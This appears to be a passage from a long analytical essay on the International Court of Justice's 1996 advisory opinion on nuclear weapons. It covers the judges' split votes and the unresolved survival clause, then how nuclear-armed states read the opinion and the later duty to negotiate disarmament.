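Oda also feared that if the Court answered general questions without any practical need, it would receive a flood of them and might turn into "a consultative or even a legislative organ". No such flood followed. Oda counted 20 advisory opinions before the two nuclear cases, and Hofbauer counts 28 requests in all by early 2023, which leaves only six more in over 25 years. She regards the two nuclear requests as the only ones of the 28 that purely served the public interest, with no particular state or people having a legal interest of its own at stake. Requests have become more frequent since early 2023, with those on climate and the right to strike that year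 and another about Israel in 2024, but they are still few.

### The danger to disarmament talks

The most serious objection was that an answer might do harm, whatever the Court concluded. The US Government argued that states had limited nuclear weapons because they had set aside their disagreement about whether the weapons were legal and concentrated on practical steps. A ruling, it said, would return them to "a fruitless debate" about its legal implications. Britain predicted that the request would harden positions and weaken confidence in existing treaties. France called the timing dismal, because for the first time all states were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests.

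Several governments without nuclear weapons shared the concern. Canada feared that the case would distract attention from the talks. Morocco said that states had only limited or banned weapons by negotiating treaties. Benin argued that a disarmament agreement works because the parties have accepted it, and that a legal opinion cannot bring about that acceptance. It added that the question did not cover the testing, production or stockpiling of nuclear weapons.

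Iran and Papua New Guinea, by contrast, expected the request to help the negotiations. The Court accepted that its opinion would be a new element in them, but it saw "no evident criteria" for preferring one prediction to another, so it did not treat the possible harm as a compelling reason to refuse.

This was candid, but it makes the objection almost impossible to sustain, because governments will nearly always disagree about the effects of an opinion the Court has not yet given. A state that could foresee damage would have to prove it in advance, and the Court did not say what proof would be enough.

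Events over the next few years did not bear out the warnings. In May 1995, with the case pending, the parties to the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) extended it indefinitely. The treaty allows five states to have nuclear weapons while they negotiate on disarmament, and requires all other parties to give them up. France strained the test-ban talks in June by announcing that it would resume testing, but it made that decision independently of the case. On 11 August President Clinton committed the United States to negotiating a ban on all nuclear explosions, however small, in a statement attached to Albright's *Letter dated 16 August 1995 from the Permanent Representative* (1995).

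In December 1995 a resolution encouraging further American and Russian arms cuts passed by 150 votes to none, with 14 abstentions (United Nations, 1995). Oda's own tables also show that the United States, Britain and France abstained in 1994 on a resolution about eventually eliminating nuclear weapons and voted for its successor a year later, although China moved the other way.

The test ban is the best check on the opponents' predictions, since so many of them mentioned it. The Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, two months after the opinion. India had blocked agreement on the text in Geneva in August, but it had announced in June, before the opinion, that it would not sign. In 2000 the nuclear-armed parties to the NPT gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. The First Committee welcomed the undertaking by 139 votes to 2, with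 16 abstentions, according to the United Nations (2000). In the same session, the committee approved a separate resolution on the Court's opinion. The legal debate that the Americans had predicted was therefore going on, but it had not prevented the undertaking.

We can't rule out that the opinion did damage, because nobody knows how the talks would have gone without it. Arms control also suffered serious setbacks when the US Senate rejected the test ban in 1999 and the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002. But the senators who voted against the test ban argued mainly about verification and the reliability of American warheads, and the Bush administration cited missile threats from other countries as its reason for leaving the missile defence treaty.

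## The 1996 opinion and the question it left unanswered

On 8 July 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would generally break the law of war, but it could not say whether this was also true for a state whose survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on that answer, and President Mohammed Bedjaoui's casting vote decided the vote in its favour. The unanswered question matters because most governments with nuclear weapons say they would use them only in extreme situations similar to that one.

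### Human rights, genocide and the environment

States that wanted the International Court of Justice to declare the use of nuclear weapons illegal relied partly on rules from outside the law of war, including the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 human rights treaty that forbids arbitrary killing. Other governments replied that the covenant was meant for peacetime. The court held that the right to life continues in war, but that the law of war determines which killings in battle are arbitrary, because states designed that law for hostilities. The covenant therefore added no separate test for nuclear weapons.

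Genocide requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group as such. Some states argued that a court could infer this intent from the use of a nuclear weapon, since anyone who fires one knows its effects. The judges answered that whether a court could do so would depend on the circumstances of each case.

In paragraph 29, the judges confirmed that every state has a general duty to see that activities under its authority respect the environment, both in other states and in areas beyond national control. The Court later relied on this passage in its climate opinion. But the 1996 judges did not believe that environmental treaties were meant to deprive a state of its right to defend itself. A state must take environmental damage into account when it assesses whether an attack is necessary and proportionate, but this requirement alone does not rule out nuclear weapons.

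### The Charter rules on force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against other states, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence against an armed attack. Neither mentions particular weapons. Customary law also requires force in self-defence to be necessary and proportionate. The judges held that proportionality does not exclude nuclear weapons in every case, though a state considering their use must take into account their effects and risks.

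They then added that even a proportionate use of force in self-defence must comply with humanitarian law, a condition that became important later. A defending state therefore has to pass two tests, one on whether it may use force at all and one on how it fights.

The judges said that threatening force is unlawful whenever using it would be. Some states argued that merely possessing nuclear weapons is an unlawful threat, because deterrence works only if the enemy believes that the owner would fire. The judges agreed that deterrence requires a credible intention to use the weapons, but said that its legality depended on the use a state had in mind. They did not rule on the policy of deterrence itself. They also avoided ruling on reprisals, except to say that any right to them would be subject to proportionality.

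### No specific ban in treaty or custom

The General Assembly had asked whether nuclear weapons are "permitted". Several states objected to the word, arguing that states need no permission to do what no rule forbids. They cited the *Lotus* case of 1927, which arose when Turkey prosecuted an officer of a French ship after a collision on the high seas. In that case, the Permanent Court said that restrictions on the independence of states cannot be presumed, an idea lawyers call the *Lotus* principle.

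The judges in 1996 said they did not need to settle the point, since the nuclear-armed states before them accepted, or did not dispute, that humanitarian law limited what they could do. Yet the judges looked for a rule prohibiting nuclear weapons rather than one permitting them, observing that weapons are illegal because states prohibit them, not because states have failed to authorize them. Their search for specific rules therefore started as it would have under the *Lotus* principle, which lets states do whatever international law does not prohibit.

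The Court found no ban on nuclear weapons in the treaties. The Hague rules of 1907 forbid poison and poisoned weapons, and the Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbids poisonous gases and "analogous" materials. Judge Weeramantry thought radiation clearly fell under these rules, but the Court said that, in practice, states had understood them to cover weapons whose main or only effect is to poison or asphyxiate. The treaties against biological and chemical weapons did not cover nuclear ones either.

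The treaties on nuclear-free zones in Latin America and the South Pacific came closer, because they have protocols in which nuclear powers promise not to use nuclear weapons against members. But the powers attached conditions. Britain, for example, reserved the right to reconsider its promise if a member of the Latin American zone committed aggression with the support of a nuclear-armed state. No party to that treaty objected. The judges thought that such treaties might foreshadow a general ban but did not amount to one.

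The question was harder to settle under customary law. No state had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and opponents of the weapons took this as evidence that states felt legally bound not to use them. The nuclear powers replied that the circumstances that might justify a strike had fortunately never arisen. Because states disagreed so deeply about why the weapons had not been used, the judges could find no *opinio juris*.

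The Assembly's own resolutions did not establish a customary ban on nuclear weapons. Many states had voted against them or abstained. The judges also noted that in the first resolution, from 1961, the Assembly had inferred from the general rules of war that nuclear weapons were illegal, which it would not have needed to do if a specific customary ban had existed. The judges did see an *opinio juris* beginning to form, but thought that "the still strong adherence to the practice of deterrence" was holding it back.

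The judges disagreed about the weight the Court gave to deterrence. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996*, Judge Shi considered deterrence an instrument of policy with no legal value in forming custom. He added that the nuclear powers and their allies, however strong, are a small part of a community of equal states. Schwebel (1996), in *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Schwebel*, emphasized that five major powers had built, deployed and relied on the weapons for fifty years, with the support of many allies. In his view, this practice could not prove that all states thought the weapons lawful, but it did prevent an *opinio juris* against them from forming.

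Schwebel's argument is more persuasive. Deterrence can be evidence of what states believe even if it is not a source of law, and a government that plans openly for nuclear use evidently does not believe that the law forbids every such use. Shi is right that a few powerful states should not be able to veto a custom, but the opposition was wider than that. Only 55 states had voted for the 1961 resolution, while 46 had voted against it or abstained.

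### Applying humanitarian law

Since there was no specific ban, the Court had to apply the general rules of humanitarian law, and it stressed two of them. A state must never attack civilians, and so must never use weapons that cannot distinguish between civilian and military targets. It must also not cause soldiers unnecessary suffering, which means more harm than is unavoidable in achieving a legitimate military aim.

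Most of these rules are older than nuclear weapons, but the judges held that they apply to all weapons, "those of the past, those of the present and those of the future". Britain, Russia and the United States had each told the Court they accepted this. The principle of neutrality, which protects states outside a war, also applies whatever weapons are used.

Britain argued that a low-yield nuclear weapon used against warships at sea, or against troops in a sparsely populated area, might kill few civilians. The International Court of Justice replied that no state had specified which circumstances would justify such a strike or whether it would tend to escalate into all-out nuclear war. Other governments argued that blast, heat and radiation can never be confined to military targets. The judges came close to this view, calling the use of nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with the rules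 of armed conflict. But they did not think they had enough before them to conclude with certainty that every use would break those rules.

Higgins (1996), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Higgins*, objected that the Court had listed the rules and then jumped to a result without applying them. Her own analysis went roughly as follows:

- The rule on unnecessary suffering requires a balance between the harm to soldiers and the military need to attack the target. It does not forbid an attack simply because the suffering would be terrible.
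- An attack on a legitimate target is unlawful if the civilian casualties would be excessive in relation to the military advantage.
- A weapon that cannot be aimed at a military target alone is unlawful in itself, but nuclear weapons differ in their effects, so each type has to be judged separately.
- Given what nuclear weapons do, the military advantage could outweigh the civilian harm only if it concerned the survival of a state or the prevention of vast suffering among its own people, and only if no other means would work.

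Schwebel applied the rules to three examples. He thought that city strikes that could kill many millions could never be lawful. A nuclear depth charge against a submarine about to launch nuclear missiles might well be lawful, because it would kill no civilians immediately and would prevent far greater harm. The lawfulness of an attack on an army in a desert would depend on the circumstances.

These examples answer the Assembly's question, which covered "any circumstance", but they are very favourable to the defender and assume that the strike would not provoke a larger nuclear exchange. Higgins, who also thought that some use might be lawful, agreed with the Court that nobody had explained persuasively when such "clean" weapons would be essential. She doubted that weapons for use in deserts or against submarines would be enough for an effective deterrent.

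### The six votes on the substance

The judges voted separately on each part of their answer.

| Paragraph | Conclusion | Vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2A | No treaty or custom specifically authorises the threat or use of nuclear weapons | 14–0 |
| 2B | No treaty or custom comprehensively and universally prohibits it | 11–3 |
| 2C | A threat or use that violates Article 2(4) and fails to meet all the requirements of Article 51 is unlawful | 14–0 |
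| 2D | Any threat or use should also comply with humanitarian law and with treaties on nuclear weapons | 14–0 |
| 2E | It would generally be unlawful, but the Court cannot decide the case of a state whose survival is at stake | 7–7, casting vote |
| 2F | States must negotiate nuclear disarmament and bring the negotiations to a conclusion | 14–0 |

Paragraph 2A has little practical effect, because the judges had also found that a state needs no specific authorisation. Even judges who wanted a total ban valued paragraphs 2C and 2D, though these may look obvious. According to the International Court of Justice, Judge Weeramantry welcomed the first ruling by an international court that these limits apply to nuclear weapons, and Judge Koroma saw it as rejecting the argument that the weapons were too new for the old rules. All fourteen judges wrote individually, a sign of the importance they gave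 the case. *Nuclear Weapons, International Law and the World Court: A historic encounter* separates what the judges agreed on from what only a narrow majority supported, and suggests that the narrow majority may have made the law look more uncertain than it was.

### What paragraph 2E leaves open

Paragraph 2E has two sentences. In the first, the general finding, the Court states that the threat or use of nuclear weapons "would generally be contrary" to the law of armed conflict, and in particular to humanitarian law. In the second, the survival clause, the Court says it "cannot conclude definitively" whether the law forbids this even in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence", when "the very survival of a State" is at stake.

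The word "generally" is itself unclear. Higgins asked whether it meant most uses, most types of weapon, or all uses except those that somehow comply with humanitarian law. She found no answer in the opinion and suspected that some of her colleagues saw the lack of clarity as a virtue.

The survival clause covers fewer situations than the right of self-defence. An attack on a border province or a naval base would entitle a state to defend itself, but would not normally threaten its survival. The judges did not define survival, which could mean the survival of the population, of the state's independence or merely of its government. A ruler who equates the state with the regime would see a threat to its survival much sooner than the population would.

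It is also unclear whose survival counts. In paragraph 97, which explains their reasoning, the judges refer to a state using nuclear weapons when "its very survival" is at stake, but in paragraph 2E they refer to the survival of "a State". The second wording could cover a nuclear power defending an ally, which matters for the many countries that rely on American protection. Judge Fleischhauer read the exception that way, since he included collective self-defence, in which one state helps another that has been attacked.

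Schwebel unintentionally gave a good example of a case the clause does not cover. In January 1991, before the war to free Kuwait, US Secretary of State James Baker warned Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, that Americans would demand vengeance if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons against their forces. Baker later wrote that he had deliberately left the impression that nuclear retaliation was possible, although the President had decided against it. Iraq had put biological agents into about 200 bombs and missile warheads but did not use them. Aziz later told the UN's chief weapons inspector, Rolf Ekeus, that the Iraqis had understood the warning as a nuclear threat.

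Schwebel called the threat "not only eminently lawful but intensely desirable". It may have saved many lives, though Ekeus himself warned against taking Aziz's account at face value. The survival of the United States was never in question, so if the warning counts as a nuclear threat, it fell under the general finding. Its defenders would then have to show that it was one of the exceptions that "generally" allows.

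### Why seven judges voted against it

The seven judges who voted against paragraph 2E disagreed with each other as much as with the majority. They had to accept or reject its two sentences together. Their individual opinions make it possible to estimate how each judge would have voted on the sentences separately.

| Judge | Main objection | General finding alone | Survival clause alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
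| Weeramantry | All use is unlawful | For | Against |
| Koroma | All use is unlawful | For, without "generally" | Against |
| Shahabuddeen | The law is clear enough to answer the question | Probably for | Against |
| Schwebel | Some use can be lawful | Possibly for | Against |
| Guillaume | Use can be lawful as a last resort | Possibly for | Probably against |
| Higgins | Some use may be lawful, and 2E is unclear and poorly reasoned | Against | Against |
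| Oda | The Court should not have answered at all | Against | Against |

Judge Shahabuddeen is the hardest of the first three to classify. According to the Court's digest of his opinion, he thought the judges should have given a definitive answer "one way or another". But he, Weeramantry and Koroma were the only judges to vote against paragraph 2B, the finding that no universal prohibition exists, so observers usually count him among those who considered all use unlawful.

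Adding those three to the seven judges who voted for paragraph 2E gives the general finding a majority of ten to four. Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory Opinion of the International Court of Justice on Nuclear Weapons* (2026) uses this count to argue that the finding of illegality had much broader support than the tied vote suggests. The count is fair, though it assumes that three judges who wanted an absolute ban would have accepted a finding qualified by "generally" over no finding at all. It may even be too low, since Schwebel called the general finding imprecise but "not unreasonable", and Guillaume thought that a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons of mass destruction only in extreme cases. Including both would make the majority twelve to two.

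Even if the judges had voted on the survival clause separately, they would probably have split seven to seven, and Bedjaoui would again have had to use his casting vote. Some of the clause's supporters were unhappy with it. The International Court of Justice reports that Judge Ranjeva hoped no court would ever have to decide along those lines again. Fleischhauer thought the judges could and should have gone further and held that nuclear weapons could remain lawful as a last resort for a state facing destruction.

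Seven of the fourteen judges, Fleischhauer and every dissenter except Oda, thought that the law supplied an answer, but they disagreed on what it was. Some of the uncertainty that the Court attributed to "the current state of international law" was therefore disagreement between judges who were each fairly sure of their own view.

The American, British and French judges voted against paragraph 2E, as did the judges from Sri Lanka, Sierra Leone, Guyana and Japan. The Chinese and Russian judges voted for it, so the split did not simply follow nationality. A full bench of fifteen could not have tied, but one judge had died in October 1995 and his successor did not sit in the case.

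### May the Court say that the law has no answer?

A *non liquet*, Latin for "it is not clear", is a court's finding that the law does not answer the question before it. The judges gave two reasons for not deciding the survival case, the state of the law and the facts available to them. If they had cited only the facts, the problem would have been a lack of evidence. Higgins pointed out that they had not limited themselves to the facts, and she seems right that their answer was therefore "undoubtedly" a *non liquet*.

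Higgins and Schwebel both thought the Court should not have declared a non liquet, a finding that the law provides no answer. Higgins accepted that the Court had sometimes declined to answer because answering would have been improper or the procedure was defective, but said it had never done so because the law was lacking. She also denied that the law was lacking here. Self-defence and humanitarian law are among the best developed parts of international law, and legal rules often seem to conflict. States may not use force, for instance, yet may use it in self-defence. She argued that it is the job of judges to decide which rule prevails in a given situation, in advisory proceedings as much as in lawsuits.

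Schwebel also argued from history. The committee of jurists that drafted the Permanent Court's Statute in 1920 allowed the judges to apply "general principles of law" as well as treaties and custom, to keep them out of what the committee's president called the "blind alley" of *non liquet*. The present Statute keeps that provision. Schwebel found it "astounding" that the Court had no opinion on the most important question of the age about the use of force, and thought it would have done better to refuse the request.

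Judge Vereshchetin gave the best defence of the majority. He reasoned that judges in a lawsuit have an actual dispute to resolve, but in an advisory opinion they report the law as they find it and must not repair its gaps or imperfections. He argued that they therefore cannot be blamed for indecision when the law itself is inconclusive. This fits the Court's assurance, when it agreed to answer, that it states the law and does not make it.

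Vereshchetin is convincing about the role of an adviser. A lawyer who tells a client that the law is unsettled has given useful advice, and false certainty would have been worse. But his defence works only if the law really was inconclusive, and the Court did little to show this. It found the facts insufficient and mentioned survival and deterrence in two short paragraphs, without further analysis. Higgins's complaint about the missing analysis applies here too, because the judges could not know that the rules gave no answer until they had tried to apply them to a state facing destruction.

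Later writers have been similarly divided. *A non liquet on nuclear weapons* (2010) calls the opinion "somewhat disappointing if not entirely unexpected" and accuses the Court of avoiding the application of humanitarian law. The Finnish legal scholar Martti Koskenniemi argued in 1997 that silence was better, because legal reasoning about when one may kill the innocent on a huge scale risks making such killing seem acceptable. The campaign lawyer Peter Weiss called the opinion "near perfect". In *Remarks of John Burroughs* (2026), Burroughs suggests that the seven judges were not ready to declare it illegal to rely on nuclear weapons to deter a nuclear attack, and that they left survival, deterrence and reprisals undecided because the three are connected.

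The silence also leaves open what a state may do when the Court says it does not know. Guillaume answered with the *Lotus* principle, under which states remain free to act as they see fit where the law is silent. He concluded that the Court had implicitly recognised that policies of deterrence are legal. Bedjaoui, who had cast the deciding vote, denied that the Court had "opened the door to the recognition of the legality" of nuclear weapons, according to IPPNW (2023), one of the groups behind the original campaign. He called these weapons "the ultimate evil" and thought it rash to rank the survival of one state above that of humanity.

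Guillaume's conclusion does not follow from the opinion as a whole. Under the *Lotus* principle, a state is free to act only where no rule forbids the act. But in paragraph 2D all fourteen judges, including Guillaume, agreed that any use of nuclear weapons should comply with humanitarian law. A strike that breaks humanitarian law is therefore already prohibited, whatever the Court left undecided about survival. His argument works only if a threat to a state's survival can suspend that law.

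### Did the judges mix two kinds of law?

International lawyers separate the UN Charter's rules on whether a state may use force from humanitarian law, which governs how states fight, whichever side started the war. A country that has been invaded may fight back, but it may not massacre the invader's civilians. If a good cause relaxed the rules of combat, they would soon protect nobody, because almost every government believes it is defending itself.

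Higgins accused the Court of blurring this distinction. She reasoned that a nuclear strike that meets both the Charter's conditions for self-defence and the rules of humanitarian law is lawful, so the Court could hardly have been uncertain about it. The survival clause must therefore concern a strike that breaks humanitarian law, which means the judges left open the possibility that a state may break that law to save itself. She observed that this went beyond anything the nuclear powers had claimed, because they had fully accepted that any use of nuclear weapons must satisfy both sets of rules.

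One can read the clause more charitably. The judges had said they could not be certain whether every use would violate humanitarian law. Perhaps they meant only that a lawful use, if one exists, would be in a case of extreme self-defence. On this reading, the threat to survival would count in the balance between military advantage and civilian harm, as it did in Higgins's own analysis, but would not excuse a violation. This reading also fits paragraph 2D and the declarations of some judges in the majority. Bedjaoui wrote that even a state in mortal danger remains bound by the "intransgressible" rules of humanitarian law, and Ranjeva stressed that those rules apply to victim and aggressor alike.

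The text gives this reading little support, however. The judges dealt with humanitarian law in paragraph 95, then began paragraph 96 with "Furthermore", followed by every state's "fundamental right" to survival and its right of self-defence. They presented survival as an additional consideration and never said that it affected the balance within humanitarian law. Fleischhauer, whose vote they needed, openly described a conflict between humanitarian law and self-defence, considered the two equal in rank, and praised the Court for not letting either prevail.

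The charge is largely justified, though it does not apply to every judge who voted for paragraph 2E. That is probably why the wording is so obscure. Bedjaoui and Fleischhauer could both support the paragraph only because it did not settle which of them was right. Koroma warned that by making legality depend on a state's survival, the Court had let the states that might use nuclear weapons judge for themselves whether they may.

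### How nuclear-armed states read the passage

Britain has been the most explicit. In a 2006 White Paper on replacing its Trident submarines, the government wrote that the Court had confirmed that the laws of armed conflict apply to nuclear weapons and had rejected the argument that their use would necessarily be unlawful. The first point is correct, but the second overstates the opinion, because the judges had said they could not determine whether that argument was valid. The government added that Britain would consider using nuclear weapons only in self-defence, including the defence of its NATO allies, and only in extreme circumstances. It repeated this in its 2021 Integrated Review of security policy.

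Scottish judges had to consider the opinion in a criminal case. In 1999 three activists threw equipment from a Trident research barge into a loch, and the trial judge told the jury to acquit them after hearing arguments based on the 1996 opinion. Scotland's High Court of Justiciary disagreed in 2001, holding that humanitarian law governs armed conflict and that Britain's peacetime deployment of Trident was not an unlawful threat.

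France and the United States use similar language. France's 2013 defence White Paper limited nuclear use to extreme circumstances of self-defence. The US Nuclear Posture Reviews of 2010, 2018 and 2022 referred to extreme circumstances in which the United States would defend its vital interests or those of its allies and partners. The 2018 review added that these could include major non-nuclear attacks on civilians or infrastructure. Since 2013, American planning guidance has required nuclear plans to follow the rules on distinction and proportionality, in line with what the United States told the Court in 1995.

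The nuclear powers had reserved a right to use the weapons in self-defence long before 1996, so the resemblance to paragraph 2E does not prove that the Court influenced these policies. They also claim a wider right than the Court left open, because a state can have vital interests at stake without its existence being in danger. Under the opinion, a strike only to protect such interests falls under the general finding, so a government that ordered one would have to rely on the word "generally" and show that the attack complied with humanitarian law. Britain and France have also tried to limit that law's reach. When Britain joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty with detailed rules to protect civilians, in 1998 and France did so in 2001, both declared that its new rules did not apply to nuclear weapons.

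China promises never to use nuclear weapons first in any circumstances, so it claims a narrower right than the survival clause might allow. India has a similar policy, but since 2003 it has reserved the right to retaliate with nuclear weapons against a major biological or chemical attack. Pakistan has made no such promise, and Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons. Under a law of September 2022, North Korea may use them if it judges that an attack on its leadership is imminent, which treats the regime's survival as the state's survival.

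Russia's policy once came closest to the Court's wording. Its military doctrines of 2010 and 2014 and its nuclear policy of 2020 allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack that threatened the very existence of the state. In November 2024, during its war in Ukraine, Russia replaced this condition with a critical threat to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. A state can lose territory and survive, so Russia now claims a right to use nuclear weapons in cases that the Court's survival clause does not cover.

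## The duty to negotiate disarmament after 1996

In paragraph 2F of the 1996 opinion, the judges agreed unanimously that states must negotiate nuclear disarmament and bring the negotiations to a conclusion, although they had split seven to seven on the use of nuclear weapons. The General Assembly had not asked about disarmament, but it has repeated the finding in a resolution every year since. The governments that wrote the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons copied the finding into its preamble. No nuclear-armed state has yet joined talks on eliminating its arsenal.

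### From pursuing negotiations to concluding them

The judges set out their reasoning in paragraphs 98 to 103. They wrote that international law was "bound to suffer" from continuing disagreement about such deadly weapons, in a passage that Burroughs considers one of the most important in the opinion. They thought the most suitable way to end the disagreement was the complete nuclear disarmament that states had long promised.

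They found that promise in Article VI of the NPT. Each party "undertakes to pursue negotiations in good faith" on measures to end the nuclear arms race at an early date and for nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty on general and complete disarmament, which would cover other weapons too.

Lawyers distinguish obligations of conduct, such as a doctor's duty to treat a patient with proper care, from obligations of result, such as a builder's duty to deliver a house. A duty to negotiate is normally an obligation of conduct, so a state must take part in meaningful talks but need not reach an agreement. In paragraph 99, the Court held that Article VI goes further and contains "an obligation to achieve a precise result", namely nuclear disarmament in all its aspects. Paragraph 2F therefore sets out a duty to pursue and "bring to a conclusion" negotiations leading to nuclear disarmament, although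 the quoted words do not appear in Article VI.

Burroughs thinks the reading is reasonable because the treaty first bars the spread of nuclear weapons, then requires talks on ending the arms race and eliminating the weapons that remain. In 2007 Christopher Ford, then the US special representative for nuclear non-proliferation, argued against this reading in a journal article. He pointed out that the text requires parties to pursue negotiations but doesn't require them to conclude any, and that the drafters had passed over more demanding proposals.

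Ford's argument is stronger on the wording, but the Court's reading makes more sense of the bargain, especially after the parties extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995. More than 170 countries had permanently given up nuclear weapons, and a promise of talks that might never produce disarmament would have been little to receive in exchange. However, the judges did not spell out this argument, and they gave only a few sentences to the step from an obligation of conduct to an obligation of result.

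The duty is also hard to apply to a single government, since no state can conclude a treaty alone. The Court set no deadline and did not explain who is at fault if talks fail. Presumably a state breaks the duty if it refuses to negotiate, or negotiates while intending to keep its weapons permanently. A state that negotiates sincerely but is refused by others has probably done what it can. If so, the obligation of result is closer to an obligation of conduct than its name suggests, although states still may not treat talks as a substitute for disarmament.

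### An answer nobody had requested

The Assembly had asked about the threat or use of nuclear weapons, but paragraph 2F concerns neither. The judges justified including it as a further aspect of the question, seen in a broader context. Schwebel voted for the paragraph but wrote that it did not respond to the question and was therefore only a *dictum*, or side remark.

Burroughs proposes a reason why the judges discussed disarmament anyway. The law of war depends on balancing harm against military advantage, but a treaty that eliminates a weapon, as the biological and chemical weapons treaties do, leaves nothing to balance. He suggests that the Court was in effect applying a principle of preventing harm on the largest scale, to civilians and civilisation as well as to the environment. This may well describe the judges' motives, but it does not answer Schwebel, because a court can have a good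 reason to discuss a subject it was not asked about.

The judges were probably unanimous in part because the text is vague. Paragraph 2F begins "There exists an obligation", without naming anyone who has it. Schwebel could read it as restating what NPT parties had already accepted, a point he called obvious. Bedjaoui argued in his declaration that the duty had become customary law and was owed to the international community as a whole.

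### States outside the treaty

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. If the duty to negotiate comes only from Article VI, it does not bind the first three, and it still binds North Korea only if its withdrawal was invalid.

The Court came close to deciding the point and then left it. In paragraph 100 it said that the duty "formally" concerned the 182 states then party to the treaty, and went on to observe that virtually all states had been involved when the Assembly adopted disarmament resolutions unanimously. Burroughs accepts that the Court never expressly called the rule customary, but thinks a close reading "virtually compels" that conclusion. His case has several parts:

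- Article VI is the kind of provision that can become a general rule, because its subject concerns every state and not just the parties.
- The Assembly has backed nuclear disarmament unanimously. The Court cited a 1954 resolution calling for a draft convention that would totally prohibit nuclear weapons. Burroughs adds one from 1978, which the Court did not cite, in which the Assembly gave nuclear weapons first priority in disarmament talks.
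- In 1995 the Security Council called on all states, and not only NPT parties, to fulfil Article VI.
- The judges closed their discussion by describing nuclear disarmament as vitally important "to the whole of the international community today".

The case for a customary duty to negotiate is weakest on *opinio juris*, the belief that the law requires a practice. A government can vote for disarmament as a goal without believing that the law already obliges it to negotiate, and the last item on the list also describes a goal. Judge Schwebel wrote that the duty would be a "dubious holding" if the Court meant it to bind states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and noted that nobody in the proceedings had argued for that.

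Better evidence came in December 1996, when the Assembly voted separately on a paragraph that underlined the Court's finding that the obligation "exists". India and Pakistan voted for it, as did North Korea, then still a party to the NPT, according to the UN General Assembly's *79th plenary meeting* (1996). Israel abstained. A vote on a sentence about an existing duty is stronger evidence of a government's legal beliefs than a vote for a world without nuclear weapons, but it is still weak support for a customary rule, since neither India nor Pakistan has behaved as if the duty constrained its weapons programme. Campaigners tend to leave out these doubts. Reaching Critical Will's *International Court of Justice and its 1996 advisory opinion*, a factsheet by a disarmament group, simply reports that the Court found all states with nuclear weapons obliged to conclude negotiations.

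### How nuclear-armed states reply

The nuclear-armed parties to the NPT are bound by Article VI but dispute what it requires and when. Britain's 2006 White Paper on replacing Trident argued that the article sets no timetable and does not prohibit a state from maintaining or updating the weapons it has. Both statements are true of the text, but they do not explain how a programme to keep nuclear weapons for several more decades fits with a duty to bring disarmament talks to a conclusion.

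The United States, Britain and France have also tried to stop new law from forming. In a 2023 joint statement, reported in the United Nations' *In Late-Day Meeting, First Committee Approves 21 Draft Resolutions on Nuclear Weapons*, they said that the TPNW, the 2017 ban treaty, was not an effective disarmament measure and rejected any argument that it reflects or contributes to customary law. Their open and repeated objections make it harder for anyone to claim later that they had accepted the treaty's rules as customary law.

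Russia told the same meeting that disarmament must proceed in phases, by consensus and without harming any party's security. At the 2026 NPT Review Conference, one of the meetings the parties hold about every five years to assess the treaty, it went further and said that efforts to build a world without nuclear weapons must be "seamlessly integrated into the framework of general and complete disarmament".

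Burroughs, who quotes the statement, objects that this comes close to making nuclear disarmament wait for the abolition of other weapons. The 1996 opinion supports this objection, because the Court treated nuclear disarmament as a result to be achieved in its own right and observed that states had so far outlawed weapons of mass destruction one type at a time. Burroughs concedes that a country would probably want limits on missile defences and conventional missiles before it gave up its last warheads. A country could reasonably demand this during negotiations, but if it were a condition for starting them, the duty would require almost nothing in practice, because general disarmament is further off than nuclear disarmament.

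### The yearly vote

Malaysia has led the follow-up resolution from the start. In the first version, resolution 51/45 M, paragraph 3 underlined the Court's unanimous conclusion, and paragraph 4 called on all states to fulfil the duty immediately by starting negotiations in 1997 on a convention to prohibit and eliminate nuclear weapons. The sponsors later postponed the starting date and eventually dropped it.

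The figures for 2000 come from the UN General Assembly's *Follow-up to the advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2000), and those for 2025 from Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*.

| Assembly vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1996, paragraph 3: the duty exists | 139 | 7 | 20 |
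| 1996, paragraph 4: start talks in 1997 | 110 | 27 | 29 |
| 1996, resolution 51/45 M as a whole | 115 | 22 | 32 |
| 2000, resolution 55/33 X as a whole | 119 | 28 | 22 |
| 2025, preamble paragraph on the TPNW | 104 | 40 | 16 |
| 2025, resolution 80/33 as a whole | 127 | 35 | 16 |

In the 1996 paragraph votes, only France, Latvia, Monaco, Romania, Turkey, Britain and the United States voted against paragraph 3, which affirmed the duty to negotiate. Eight NATO members accepted that duty and voted for the paragraph: Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Germany, Iceland, Italy, Luxembourg and Norway. Minutes later all eight voted against paragraph 4, which called for negotiations to begin the following year. Russia abstained on both paragraphs and then voted against the resolution as a whole. China voted for both paragraphs and the resolution.

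Support for the whole resolution has grown slightly, from 62 percent of the UN's members in 1996 to 66 percent in 2025. Opposition has grown faster, from 12 to 18 percent, while the number of abstentions has halved. Some governments moved from abstaining to voting against, including Denmark, Iceland and Norway by 2000. Of the 28 countries that voted against the resolution in 2000, 24 are NATO members today.

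States are also divided over the TPNW, since a government can endorse the Court's finding and still object to the treaty that others derive from it. In 2025, the paragraph on the TPNW received 23 fewer votes in favour than the resolution as a whole, partly because 18 fewer states took part in that vote. India, which had backed the resolution in 1996 and 2000, was among the states that asked for votes on the text or its paragraphs, as were the United States, Britain and France.

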